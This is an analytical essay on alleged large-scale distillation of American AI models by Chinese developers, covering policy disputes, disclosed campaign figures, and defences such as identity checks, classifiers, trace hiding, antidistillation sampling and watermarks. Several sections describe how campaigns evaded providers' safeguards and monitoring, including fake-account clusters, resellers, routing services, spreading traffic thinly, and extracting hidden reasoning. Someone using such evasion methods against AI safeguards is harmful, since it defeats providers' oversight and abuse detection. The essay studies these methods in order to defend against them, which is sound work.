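Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the Allen Institute's Olmo models, agrees in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that some Chinese developers abuse American APIs and that stopping them is important. He would rather call this jailbreaking or abuse than a "distillation attack", a phrase he fears will make an ordinary technique sound criminal. He notes that Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Allen Institute distilled Olmo from a mixture of open and closed ones.

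Lambert describes a case in which it's hard to tell whether a model counts as distilled. A researcher uses a GPT model to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text. The small model then processes a large number of documents, and the researcher trains a third model on the results. If the law penalized distillation, a university laboratory might need a lawyer to find out whether the third model was distilled from GPT, and OpenAI could afford a lawyer much more easily than the laboratory could.

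Liability might also extend to people who have never distilled anything. Tishler imagines a start-up that builds its product on an open-weight model and later learns that the model's developer had distilled it from a closed one against the rules. Under federal trade secret law, someone who "had reason to know" of a misappropriation can be liable, but it's unclear how this test applies to weights that anyone can download. Since the September advisory, a start-up that uses one of the six companies' models might find it harder to claim it didn't know.

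Lambert doesn't expect any bill to ban open models outright, but he worries that legal uncertainty will scare American academics and small companies away from Chinese ones, which have no immediate substitute. He estimates that a replacement with a real community of users would take at least six months, and that many researchers would move to closed platforms in the meantime. The Chinese developers would probably continue distilling.

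A large part of the American industry made a similar case in Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the letter came four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, and none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model.

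These companies had commercial reasons to favour open models; Nvidia, for example, sells chips to the people who run them. But Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined within days, while Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's signature is more telling than Google's because OpenAI has complained about distillation and competes with the open models the letter defends.

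The main proposals so far are narrower than these fears suggest. H.R. 8283 targets foreign entities, and Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. A crackdown on false accounts would pose little risk to a university that opens accounts in its own name. Leaving defence to the companies would also burden researchers, because hidden reasoning traces and identity checks affect honest customers too.

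A stronger objection is that helping OpenAI and Anthropic enforce their terms against building competing models would also protect them from domestic competitors, because the terms apply to American start-ups as much as to DeepSeek. Sokhansanj warns that AI capabilities and economic power will become more concentrated if frontier companies are allowed to learn from everyone else but nobody is allowed to learn from them.

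A sanction could also hurt American users of Chinese models, depending on its form. If the government stopped Moonshot from buying American services, companies that had already downloaded its weights could keep running them. A ban on using Moonshot's models would hurt those companies and do little to stop Moonshot from collecting Claude's answers.

### The Chinese replies

The Chinese government rejects both the accusation and the remedies. The day after Kratsios issued NSTM-4, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American claims "utterly groundless" (Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026). In September another spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). This blanket denial is hard to reconcile with Chinese research,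 described by the Jamestown Foundation, that openly discusses distilling Western models' reasoning, including for military use.

In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and US officials threatened sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt that the Chinese models relied on distillation. The interval is weak evidence, because a developer can fine-tune a nearly finished model on another model's answers fairly quickly. MiniMax redirected much of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

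Moonshot attributed K3's performance to original improvements in its architecture, according to 德正 (2026), writing for Deutsche Welle's Chinese service. Both this explanation and the accusation could be true, since a developer can train a new architecture on Claude's answers.

China's Ministry of Commerce supports its charge of a double standard by saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Nemotron is one example, but Chinese developers publish those models for others to use. In September the ministry also challenged the prohibition itself. *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) accuses some American companies of abusing their market position by imposing unfair terms, such as broad geographic restrictions. This argument at least addresses the American complaint, but the companies' legal position is strongest on geographic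 restrictions. Henderson and Lemley note that American law gives companies wide freedom to choose their customers, and they consider terms that forbid competition much more doubtful.

Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), a commentary on NSTM-4, is more candid. It also alleges a double standard, and one of its examples is the American company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That example doesn't fit, because Moonshot had published the model's weights for anyone to use. The commentary is more persuasive when it argues that a developer can't acquire an efficient architecture by distillation. It cites DeepSeek's own methods for making models cheaper to run, which count against the view that Chinese progress is merely copying.

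But distillation can be a shortcut, as is acknowledged in the commentary, and American restrictions could suddenly make late-stage training more expensive and leave a shortage of good synthetic data. If so, Chinese developers depend on American outputs to some extent, and losing them would hurt, at least for a while. In the longer run, according to the commentary, restrictions would speed up China's own innovation.

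The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned against relying on distillation well before Washington made any threats. In *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), they called it an "alluring shortcut" and argued that laboratories that depend on it neglect their own infrastructure, and that students who learn only shortcuts miss the chance to become good at solving hard problems.

According to Lambert, the technology investor Kevin Xu argues that Chinese companies addicted to distillation will never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give the United States a short-term advantage but perhaps a stronger competitor later.

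If Xu is right, American companies should hesitate to defend themselves even without the government's help. But he assumes that distillation replaces original research, and if the accusations are true, DeepSeek has done both. A government that expects the next few years of AI development to matter most might also accept a stronger competitor later in exchange for a lead now.

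## What one company can see of a campaign spread across many models

Anthropic wrote in February that no company could solve the distillation problem alone, but a single company can detect some campaigns. Anthropic has found several mostly in its own logs. However, a company acting alone can't tell how big a campaign is once some of the traffic goes to competitors' models, or reaches its own model through a business that hides the customer.

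### The campaigns disclosed so far

Almost all the public numbers come from the victims. Just Security recounts that OpenAI, in a February memo to the House select committee, accused DeepSeek employees of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its access restrictions. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* covers that memo and Google's disclosure of the same month. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* covers the June letter to two senators about Alibaba.

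Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, is by far the most detailed source and describes campaigns by seven Chinese developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, covers an operation in July. Johnson's article *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) gives the figures for that operation.

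| Disclosed in 2026 | By | Accused developer | Volume | Accounts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI (memo) | DeepSeek | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| February | Google | not named | over 100,000 prompts | none reported | none reported |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | about 24,000 for all three developers | none reported |
| | | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | | |
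| | | MiniMax | over 13 million | | |
| June | Anthropic (letter) | Alibaba | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | May to July |
| | | Moonshot | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July |
| | | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | none reported | 14 days in July |
| | | Z.AI | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July |
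| | | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April |
| | | SenseTime, MiniMax | none reported | none reported | none reported |
| September | OpenAI | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | 16,000 prompts on 24 and 25 July | 4,000 on those two days; 15,000 under suspicion by 28 July | 1 to 28 July |

These numbers don't measure the same thing. OpenAI counted prompts that fitted one extraction pattern on two days, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to each developer, over periods of very different lengths. Anthropic's September figures work out to about 1.6 million exchanges per day for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot, 200,000 for Z.AI and 20,000 for Xiaomi. DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but it sent more than three times as many exchanges per day during the periods counted. DeepSeek looked like a minor offender in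 February, with 150,000 exchanges, but that is only about four hours of its traffic in July.

The two Alibaba figures both cover the five weeks from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The total from late April to the end of July is therefore between 151 million, if the later count includes every exchange in the letter, and about 180 million, if it includes none.

The letter's total works out at 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if the September count includes all of those exchanges, the remaining 122 million would average about 2.2 million a day over the eight weeks after 5 June. Either Alibaba more than tripled its traffic, or Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba a good deal of spring traffic that it had missed when it wrote the letter. The first is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The second would mean that Anthropic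 had badly undercounted a campaign it was already watching.

### Several American suppliers at once

All six developers named in the joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI took outputs from at least two American companies. MiniMax used Claude and Gemini, while Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI used Claude and GPT. DeepSeek and Moonshot each used Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

The agencies list 12 American models for DeepSeek and 18 for Moonshot, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* repeats those counts. The count of 18 is slightly too high because the list includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Nano Banana, which is the same model's popular name. The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, a freely available model that a developer can run on its own machines, where OpenAI would not see how it is used.

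According to the agencies, the developers spread their operations over several providers "to avoid single-point detection" and because each developer wanted the best capabilities of each American model. A developer that wants Claude's coding and Gemini's images has to go to both companies, so the campaigns would probably be spread out to some extent even if nobody were looking for them.

Z.AI's preparations for its GLM 5.3 model show how little of a campaign each company might see. According to Anthropic, Z.AI researchers turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises, had another American company's top model solve them, and mostly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions. The other company would have seen someone practising on security puzzles, which is common and usually innocent, while Anthropic would have seen a customer getting answers marked. Anthropic did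 work out what was going on, apparently because it had already traced the accounts to Z.AI.

### What each business in the chain can see

Between a Chinese developer and an American model there may be several businesses, each with a different view of the traffic. CNAS sorts the available evidence into four kinds of signal:

- Content: what the request asks for, and what the model answers.
- Identity: the account, its age, how the customer pays, and whether the person using the credentials owns them.
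- Network: where the request comes from, and whether that fits the account's registered address.
- Behaviour: how much the customer sends over time, whether many accounts use the same template, and how fast they move to a new model.

A developer sees nearly all of a distillation campaign's activity on its own API but none of the activity on competitors' APIs. Doubts about antitrust and communications-privacy law make it slow to share information with those competitors.

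A developer may also know little about requests for its own models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. A request for Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon, which has all four signals, while Anthropic may have hardly any. Amazon can't hand over all of them, because it promises customers that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Taken literally, this promise covers only content, so Amazon could still tell Anthropic about an account's payment details or network origin. But CNAS describes other obstacles inside the cloud companies. Privacy commitments may limit even internal use of the evidence, which can be scattered among security, trust-and-safety and sales teams, and complicated contracts can leave it unclear whether the cloud company or the developer is responsible for stopping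 a campaign.

Anthropic said in February that networks of fraudulent accounts were sending requests through third-party clouds as well as its own API, but it has not broken down its disclosed totals by route. If it can't see most of the cloud traffic, the totals leave that traffic out.

Commercial routing services, such as OpenRouter and Eden AI, have many honest customers, some of whom want a backup in case one model fails. These services can forward requests under their own credentials and from their own servers. The model's developer then sees what a request says but sees the routing service as its sender. The developer may also receive only a fraction of the customer's requests, because the rest went to other companies' models. The routing service could identify the customer but doesn't have to. OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to models whose owners permit distillation,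 but the setting is optional, so it doesn't stop someone who wants to distill a model without permission.

A distiller can also run free routing software on its own servers. The software divides up requests in the same way, but the distiller holds the identifying records, so an American company has no third party to ask for them. The software doesn't disguise its user by itself, but distillers can combine it with services that do. CNAS considers the software impossible to regulate because anyone can set up another copy from the public code.

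A transfer station that forwards requests can in principle read them, while one that only sells credentials may know very little, and neither has any reason to share what it knows. For the American company, the identity and network signals lead to someone other than the developer running the campaign. The behavioural signal is also less clear, because the station mixes the campaign's requests with its other customers' translation and coding jobs.

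Anthropic calls the result a "hydra cluster", a network of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and third-party clouds. When Anthropic bans one account, a new one replaces it. The network of more than 20,000 accounts was one such cluster. But a transfer station can't hide the request itself, because the model has to read it to answer. The content of requests is therefore the only signal that reaches the company serving the model by every route.

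Even the content of requests is little help in detecting distillation when genuine users wrote them for their own purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot had been forwarding requests from users of its Kimi model to Claude, showing them Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of outside coding tools.

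Data vendors sold SenseTime records of other people's conversations with Claude. SenseTime didn't need an account to get these, and Anthropic could have watched every conversation as it happened without seeing anything wrong. It helped Anthropic that SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. MiniMax seems to have set up its own source of exchanges. Through a shell company, it ran a reseller that offered Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but none of MiniMax's, so Anthropic inferred that the business existed to collect exchanges.

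### Adding up weak signals

A small calculation shows how comparing signals across companies could help, and how much depends on the assumptions.

Suppose four companies each count the requests that match some suspicious pattern. Each company scores the week by how many standard deviations the count is above normal (a standard deviation is the typical size of the ordinary ups and downs), and it raises an alarm at 3. A campaign spread evenly over the four pushes each score to 1.5, so nobody raises an alarm. Now suppose they add their scores. The sum is 6. If the ordinary ups and downs at the four companies are independent, the sum of four scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, and the combined score is

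$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4}{\sqrt{4}} = \frac{4 \times 1.5}{2} = 3$$

which is just enough for an alarm.

A single company could instead lower its own alarm threshold to 1.5, but it would get many more false alarms. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 6.7% of innocent groups of accounts will score above 1.5 by chance, and about 0.13% will score above 3. A company that scored 1,000 innocent groups every week would have to investigate about 67 of them at the lower threshold, compared with one or two at the higher.

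Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. When a popular coding tool starts sending more requests to all four companies, or students everywhere go back to university, all four counts rise together. If the correlation between any two companies' normal variation is $\rho$, the combined score becomes

$$Z = \frac{6}{\sqrt{4 + 12\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ this is 2.2, too low for an alarm. With $\rho = 1$ it is 1.5, and the companies gain nothing by pooling. They can correct for shared causes they know about, such as a holiday, but a new tool might look a lot like a new campaign.

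Pooling can also make a campaign harder to detect. If the whole campaign targets one company, and that company scores 3 while the other three score 0, the combined score is only 1.5. The companies would need to keep their own alarms as well as the joint one, and accept a few more false alarms overall.

A company can also combine its own scores from several weeks. If it scores 1.5 for four weeks in a row, and the weeks are independent, the combined score is again 3. Against a campaign as long as Alibaba's, which lasted more than three months, sharing mostly triggers the alarm sooner, in the first week instead of the fourth in this example. That is still valuable, because the distiller keeps whatever it collects in the meantime. Sharing matters more against a developer that keeps moving from one company's models to another's, since no single company then has four suspicious weeks to combine.

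A distiller could evade the joint alarm, up to a point, by spreading its campaign across more companies. The same campaign spread over nine companies would score 0.67 at each and 2 when pooled. But a developer that wants frontier outputs can't easily find nine companies to take them from, and the agencies name only four American model families in their summary of the campaigns.

The calculation assumes that all four companies are counting the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to discover that a group of accounts at one belongs with a group at the other, which is probably the hardest part. A single solid link, such as the same payment card or the same peculiar template, could be stronger evidence than any combined score. The calculation understates the benefit of sharing when such links exist, but if the distiller has avoided leaving any, the companies may never know which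 scores to add.

### What companies have found by themselves

A single company can see a good deal of a campaign. In February Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with high confidence. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and Moonshot's to senior staff whose public profiles matched details in the requests. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and confirmed the attribution by comparing the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans. By September Anthropic had evidence that some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

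OpenAI's July case is further evidence that dividing traffic among many accounts at one company does little to hide a campaign. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts, an average of four each. No limit on individual accounts would have caught them, but OpenAI could see thousands of accounts following the same pattern.

In November OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a longer account of its defences. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, OpenAI was banning thousands of coordinated accounts a week, at times tens of thousands, and taking down whole networks at once. OpenAI can examine its own accounts together without anyone's permission, but it can't do the same with Google's accounts.

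Still, both companies had some outside help. For its February attributions, Anthropic relied "in some cases" on corroboration from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms, though it didn't say which cases. OpenAI opened its investigation into DeepSeek in early 2025 together with Microsoft, according to TechInformed.

The July case also left questions that a second company might have helped answer. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July and didn't stop it completely until 28 July. It could link only a core cluster to people working for Moonshot, and it wasn't sure whether the rest was related. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence even for the Moonshot link. The operators had found a way to make a model turn its protected reasoning back into readable text. In its September report, Anthropic described what appears to be the same method,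 which both Moonshot and DeepSeek had used against Claude.

If Anthropic already knew this in July, it may have had the information OpenAI was missing, including that some of the unexplained users might have been DeepSeek's. OpenAI has since shared details with the Frontier Model Forum and says other companies' models have the same weakness.

The published cases probably include a disproportionate number of careless operators, so they are weak evidence of how often attribution succeeds in general. Anthropic could name Moonshot in February partly because the requests contained details that pointed to Moonshot's senior staff. A more careful developer would have left fewer traces, and Anthropic might then have banned the accounts without learning whose they were.

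### How much nobody has found

CNAS says that the disclosed figures cover only what companies detected and chose to publish, and that the true volume is "likely far larger". It is almost certainly larger, but the evidence doesn't show by how much, because nobody knows what share companies detect. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek rose from 150,000 exchanges to 12.1 million, but DeepSeek may have expanded its campaign, Anthropic may have become better at recognising it, or both. OpenAI's rising number of bans is ambiguous in the same way.

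Comparing sources reveals a little more. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse StepFun of distilling four Claude models between late 2025 and early 2026, but neither of Anthropic's published lists of distillers includes StepFun. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic reports that the requests Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes in any detail is Z.AI's.

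Anthropic may have known more than it published, or it might not have noticed Moonshot if Moonshot reached Fable through a cloud provider or bought transcripts from a reseller. The agencies could also be mistaken, as they seem to have been about some of DeepSeek's dates. But if they are right and Anthropic didn't know, even the company with the best public record missed one developer completely and part of another's campaign.

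The number of developers can be roughly estimated with a method ecologists use to work out how many animals they haven't caught. They compare two separate catches. The more animals appear in both, the fewer both catches probably missed. Anthropic has named seven distillers and the agencies six, with five on both lists. The estimate is $7 \times 6 / 5 = 8.4$ developers in total, and the two lists together already contain eight.

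The true number is probably higher. The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but the agencies presumably read Anthropic's disclosures, and a very large campaign is easier for everyone to find. A small developer that distils quietly, or only buys transcripts, could easily be missing from both. The estimate gives some reason to think that most of the large Chinese distillers are already known, but it doesn't measure how much any of them took.

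The most useful evidence of a campaign's volume would be counts from several companies covering the same weeks. Moonshot's campaign would be an obvious choice, since Anthropic and OpenAI both caught it in July and the agencies say it also used Gemini and Grok models. But Anthropic has published a total for three months and OpenAI a count for two days, while Google's only figure is from February and is not attributed to a named developer. The table includes no disclosures from xAI.

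## How well companies' own defences work, and where blocked campaigns go

A company that suspects a campaign can turn the customer away, hide more of its model's working, or change the answers it sends back. It can also mark its outputs so it can later test whether another developer trained on them. All of these measures have some downside for honest customers. A campaign that one company blocks may also move to another company's model.

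### Keeping distillers out

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese developer needs accounts that appear to be someone else's. In February the company tightened its identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic considers these common routes for fraudulent accounts. A student or a two-person start-up has fewer documents to show than a bank, so stricter checks mostly inconvenience people with no intention of distilling a model. Regional limits shut out honest customers in China altogether.

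It's hard to tell how well these checks work, because Anthropic knows how many applicants it has rejected but not how many impostors it has accepted. The checks also don't cover people who use Claude through a reseller.

Classifiers are programs that score requests or accounts by how closely they resemble known distillation. They are meant to catch impostors who have already gained access. Anthropic uses tools to look for attempts to draw out Claude's reasoning and for coordinated activity across accounts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*.

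Because distillers are rare, even a good classifier will mostly flag honest customers. Suppose a hypothetical company has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers. Its classifier catches 90% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 distиllers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones, or about eleven honest accounts for every distiller's account. The company can't ban them all, so it has to investigate further or find a milder response.

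Rate limits cap how much an account can send in a given period. They make a campaign more expensive because the distiller needs more accounts, but they also limit honest customers with heavy workloads. They do little against a campaign spread as thinly as the one OpenAI found in July.

### Hiding the working

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse a student model performs when a developer hides its own model's reasoning traces and shows only answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems.

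| What the student trained on | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8% correct | 1.0% correct |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| The commercial models' working as well | 52% to 55% | 12% to 16% |

Leaving out the working removed about 95% of the student's improvement on the school problems, and between 8% and 33% on the competition problems, depending on the teacher. The student's starting scores were so low that some of its improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer, so the 95% could overstate what a more capable student would lose. Summaries, which some developers show instead of full traces, taught the student less, but still a useful amount.

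Mathematics is also a favourable case for hiding traces, because the answer is often a single number. But a customer who asks for a program receives all of it, and a distiller can train on it without seeing how the model planned it. Hiding traces does even less against a developer that uses Claude to grade its own model's work, since the developer needs only the grade.

When a company hides its model's reasoning traces, honest users can no longer check how the model reached its conclusion. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) calls this loss of information substantial and proposes rewording the traces instead, so that people can still follow them.

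### Altering the answers

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised altering answers to suspected distillers. The appeal is that a banned distiller knows at once that it needs a new account, but it might not notice slightly worse answers.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter and colleagues, 2025) had already tested a related method. It adjusts the probabilities from which a model draws each next token, to keep the model's reasoning plausible but make it less useful for training a student model. Because the provider doesn't know which model will be trained on its outputs, it tunes the defence against a small model of its own, called a proxy.

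Allouah and colleagues compared this with a cheaper method, which blends the provider's model with the proxy:

$$p_{\text{released}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{provider}}(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma} \; p_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

$y$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the provider's model gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, while the proxy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the two tokens become equally likely. The provider's model then writes more like a weaker model, which leaves the student less to learn.

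In their main experiment, the provider's model had 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.) They trained one student in the ordinary way and another that adapted its training to the defence. On GSM8K they found:

| Defence | Provider's accuracy | Ordinary student | Adapted student | Time to generate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
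| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blending with the proxy | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's accuracy by 23 points but the adapted student's by only 5, about as much as the provider's own accuracy fell. Blending protected slightly better and took less computing time. On MATH, where the student reached only 15% without a defence, the ordinary student scored 9% and the adapted student 13% under either defence. Allouah and colleagues deliberately allowed the student only a simple form of adaptation, so a determined distiller would probably lose less.

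The wrong settings can also make the provider's own model less accurate. When the researchers switched to a smaller proxy without changing the strength of antidistillation sampling, the accuracy of the provider's model fell to 21%.

Defences can make a model's output worse for honest users in ways that accuracy scores don't measure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes correct answers whose reasoning contained meaningless fragments or switched between languages. Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found incoherent syntax and chains of repetition in the output of existing defences. Accuracy can suffer too, and *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) found that strong protection often came with a notable drop in it. Each of these papers proposes a method meant to degrade output less.

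*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published result. A second model rewrote the provider's reasoning before the customer saw it. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.7% to 8.6% for the student, the model trained on that reasoning, while the provider's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Neither of the two kinds of adapted student tested did any better.

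The provider's improvement probably wouldn't carry over to a frontier developer. The rewriting model was about 17 times as large as the model it was protecting and corrected some of that model's mistakes, but a company defending its best model has no better one to correct it. Allouah and colleagues also found that, in the rewritten training data Ma's team released, the median piece of reasoning had shrunk from 240 words to 2. That is close to hiding the reasoning altogether, and the student's 8.6% is not far from the 3.4% that Allouah's student reached on answers alone.

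All these experiments used models far smaller than the ones in dispute. *Information-Preserving Reformulation* tested students with up to 32 billion parameters, but a 3-billion-parameter student is about a thousandth the size of the flagship Z.AI was training in November. Ma and colleagues found that their rewriting harmed stronger students more, which is encouraging for the defence if the pattern holds at larger sizes.

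A more serious gap is that most of this research is on ways to alter visible reasoning while trying to leave the final answer intact. To follow the agencies' advice, a developer that already hides its reasoning would have to alter the answer itself, for example by returning a slightly worse program. In the classifier example above, eleven honest customers would get worse programs for every distiller who did. Unlike customers who are wrongly banned, they wouldn't know to complain. Altered answers would also have reached Kimi users when Moonshot was forwarding their requests to Claude.

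Companies should therefore require much stronger evidence to alter an account's answers than to ask for identification. Altering answers makes most sense for accounts that a company has already traced to a distiller and would otherwise ban. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* says more generally that such safeguards mustn't degrade service for legitimate paying customers.

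### Marking outputs as evidence

A company can also put a statistical pattern or a hidden association in its outputs. A student model picks it up in training, and the company can test for it later. *Watermark Basins* (2026) points out that this detection happens after the fact and leaves the deployed model untouched. A mark therefore doesn't prevent distillation, and deters it only if somebody is prepared to act on the evidence.

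Ma and colleagues got promising results by planting a secret association in 10% of their reasoning traces and then questioning "student" models trained on them. With five questions, they detected a student with 8 billion parameters in all 100 trials, with no false alarms. They detected a 3-billion-parameter student 55% of the time with five questions and 99% of the time with twenty. The association survived three kinds of attempt to remove it, all of which made the student worse at mathematics.

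*TextSeal* (2026) tested three statistical watermarks by examining the student's predictions directly, which is possible when the developer has published its weights, as Chinese developers often do. All three passed into the student, and the probability of the strongest signal arising by chance was about $4 \times 10^{-110}$. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), Xu, Robey and colleagues chose marks to be as detectable as possible in a student. Even without knowing the student's architecture, they detected these marks more strongly than earlier methods allowed, with little loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and code.

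Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU AI Act. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key helps determine which word Claude uses when several would do equally well. Anthropic measured no loss of quality. The watermark is sparse in factual passages and code, where there is often only one right choice, and it can't identify the user. These limits make it a poor tool against distillers, who have often wanted Claude for its coding.

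Even a perfect watermark would show only that a model had trained on Claude's words, not how the developer got them. Honest customers publish text that Claude wrote, and any developer that trains on web pages will train on some of it. As watermarked text spreads, a faint mark in a model will become weaker evidence that its developer used fake accounts. A strong mark, or one that Anthropic had sent only to accounts it suspected, would be much harder to explain innocently.

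### Signs that the safeguards slowed Chinese developers

Laboratory tests don't show how much defences hinder a real distillation campaign. The most direct evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts against distillation had slowed Chinese AI development. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.AI's flagship model, GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, was behind schedule, but Reuters cited only one of them as attributing the delay to safeguards.

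A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had also slowed that company's work, and that the latest releases from Google and Meta had become attractive substitutes (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond.

Each of the two claims about distillation therefore rests on a single anonymous source, and the many outlets that repeated them add no confirmation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also described US companies and the government as clamping down together on Chinese developers, but it may have relied on some of the same sources.

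The sources' incentives make their claims somewhat more believable. Someone close to a late project might well blame American safeguards for the delay, but that amounts to admitting that Z.AI and Moonshot relied on the outputs of American models, which the Chinese government denies. The sources could have blamed the chip restrictions without admitting anything.

The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres can't explain much of Z.AI's delay, although chips are the obvious alternative explanation. The rule took effect on 19 November, a week before the report, and the delay already existed by then. Z.AI was aiming for a November release and still hadn't finished training. According to The Business Times, it had hoped to finish by the end of the year.

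Other chip problems could have started sooner. Constantin notes that Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, and moving to new hardware often causes delays. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists still-maturing chip technology as a threat alongside export controls and the distillation crackdown. GLM-5.5 is also about four times as large as the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released on 23 November. A jump of that size can go wrong for ordinary reasons. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that's true, the late flagship has set Z.AI back less than the schedule suggests.

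Reuters reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The report doesn't quantify how safeguards against distillation affect the company.

The September advisory already listed several Gemini models among those Moonshot had used, so the claim that Moonshot has only now begun to distil Google's models needs qualifying. Moonshot is probably relying on Google more than it used to. Meta does seem to be a new target, since the advisory named none of its models.

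The safeguards probably slowed both companies, which is more than some observers expected, though nobody outside the companies can estimate by how much. Uren (2026) took a pessimistic view in July in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, and Moonshot's reported switch shows he had reason to.

### Displacement and the weakest link

Displacement occurs when a campaign moves from a well-defended model to a less defended one. It can make a strong defence much less valuable than it looks.

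Suppose company A blocks 90% of a campaign. If the distiller has nowhere else to go, it loses 90% of the value. But suppose company B has no defences, and its outputs are 90% as useful for training. The distiller switches to B and loses only 10%. In general, if A blocks a share $b_A$ of the campaign, B blocks a share $b_B$, and B's outputs are worth a fraction $q$ of A's, the distiller keeps

$$\max\{\,1 - b_A,\; q\,(1 - b_B)\,\}$$

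of the original value. With $q = 0.9$ and B undefended, the distiller switches as soon as A blocks more than 10%. Everything A spends on blocking more than that protects A's own outputs but takes nothing further from the distiller.

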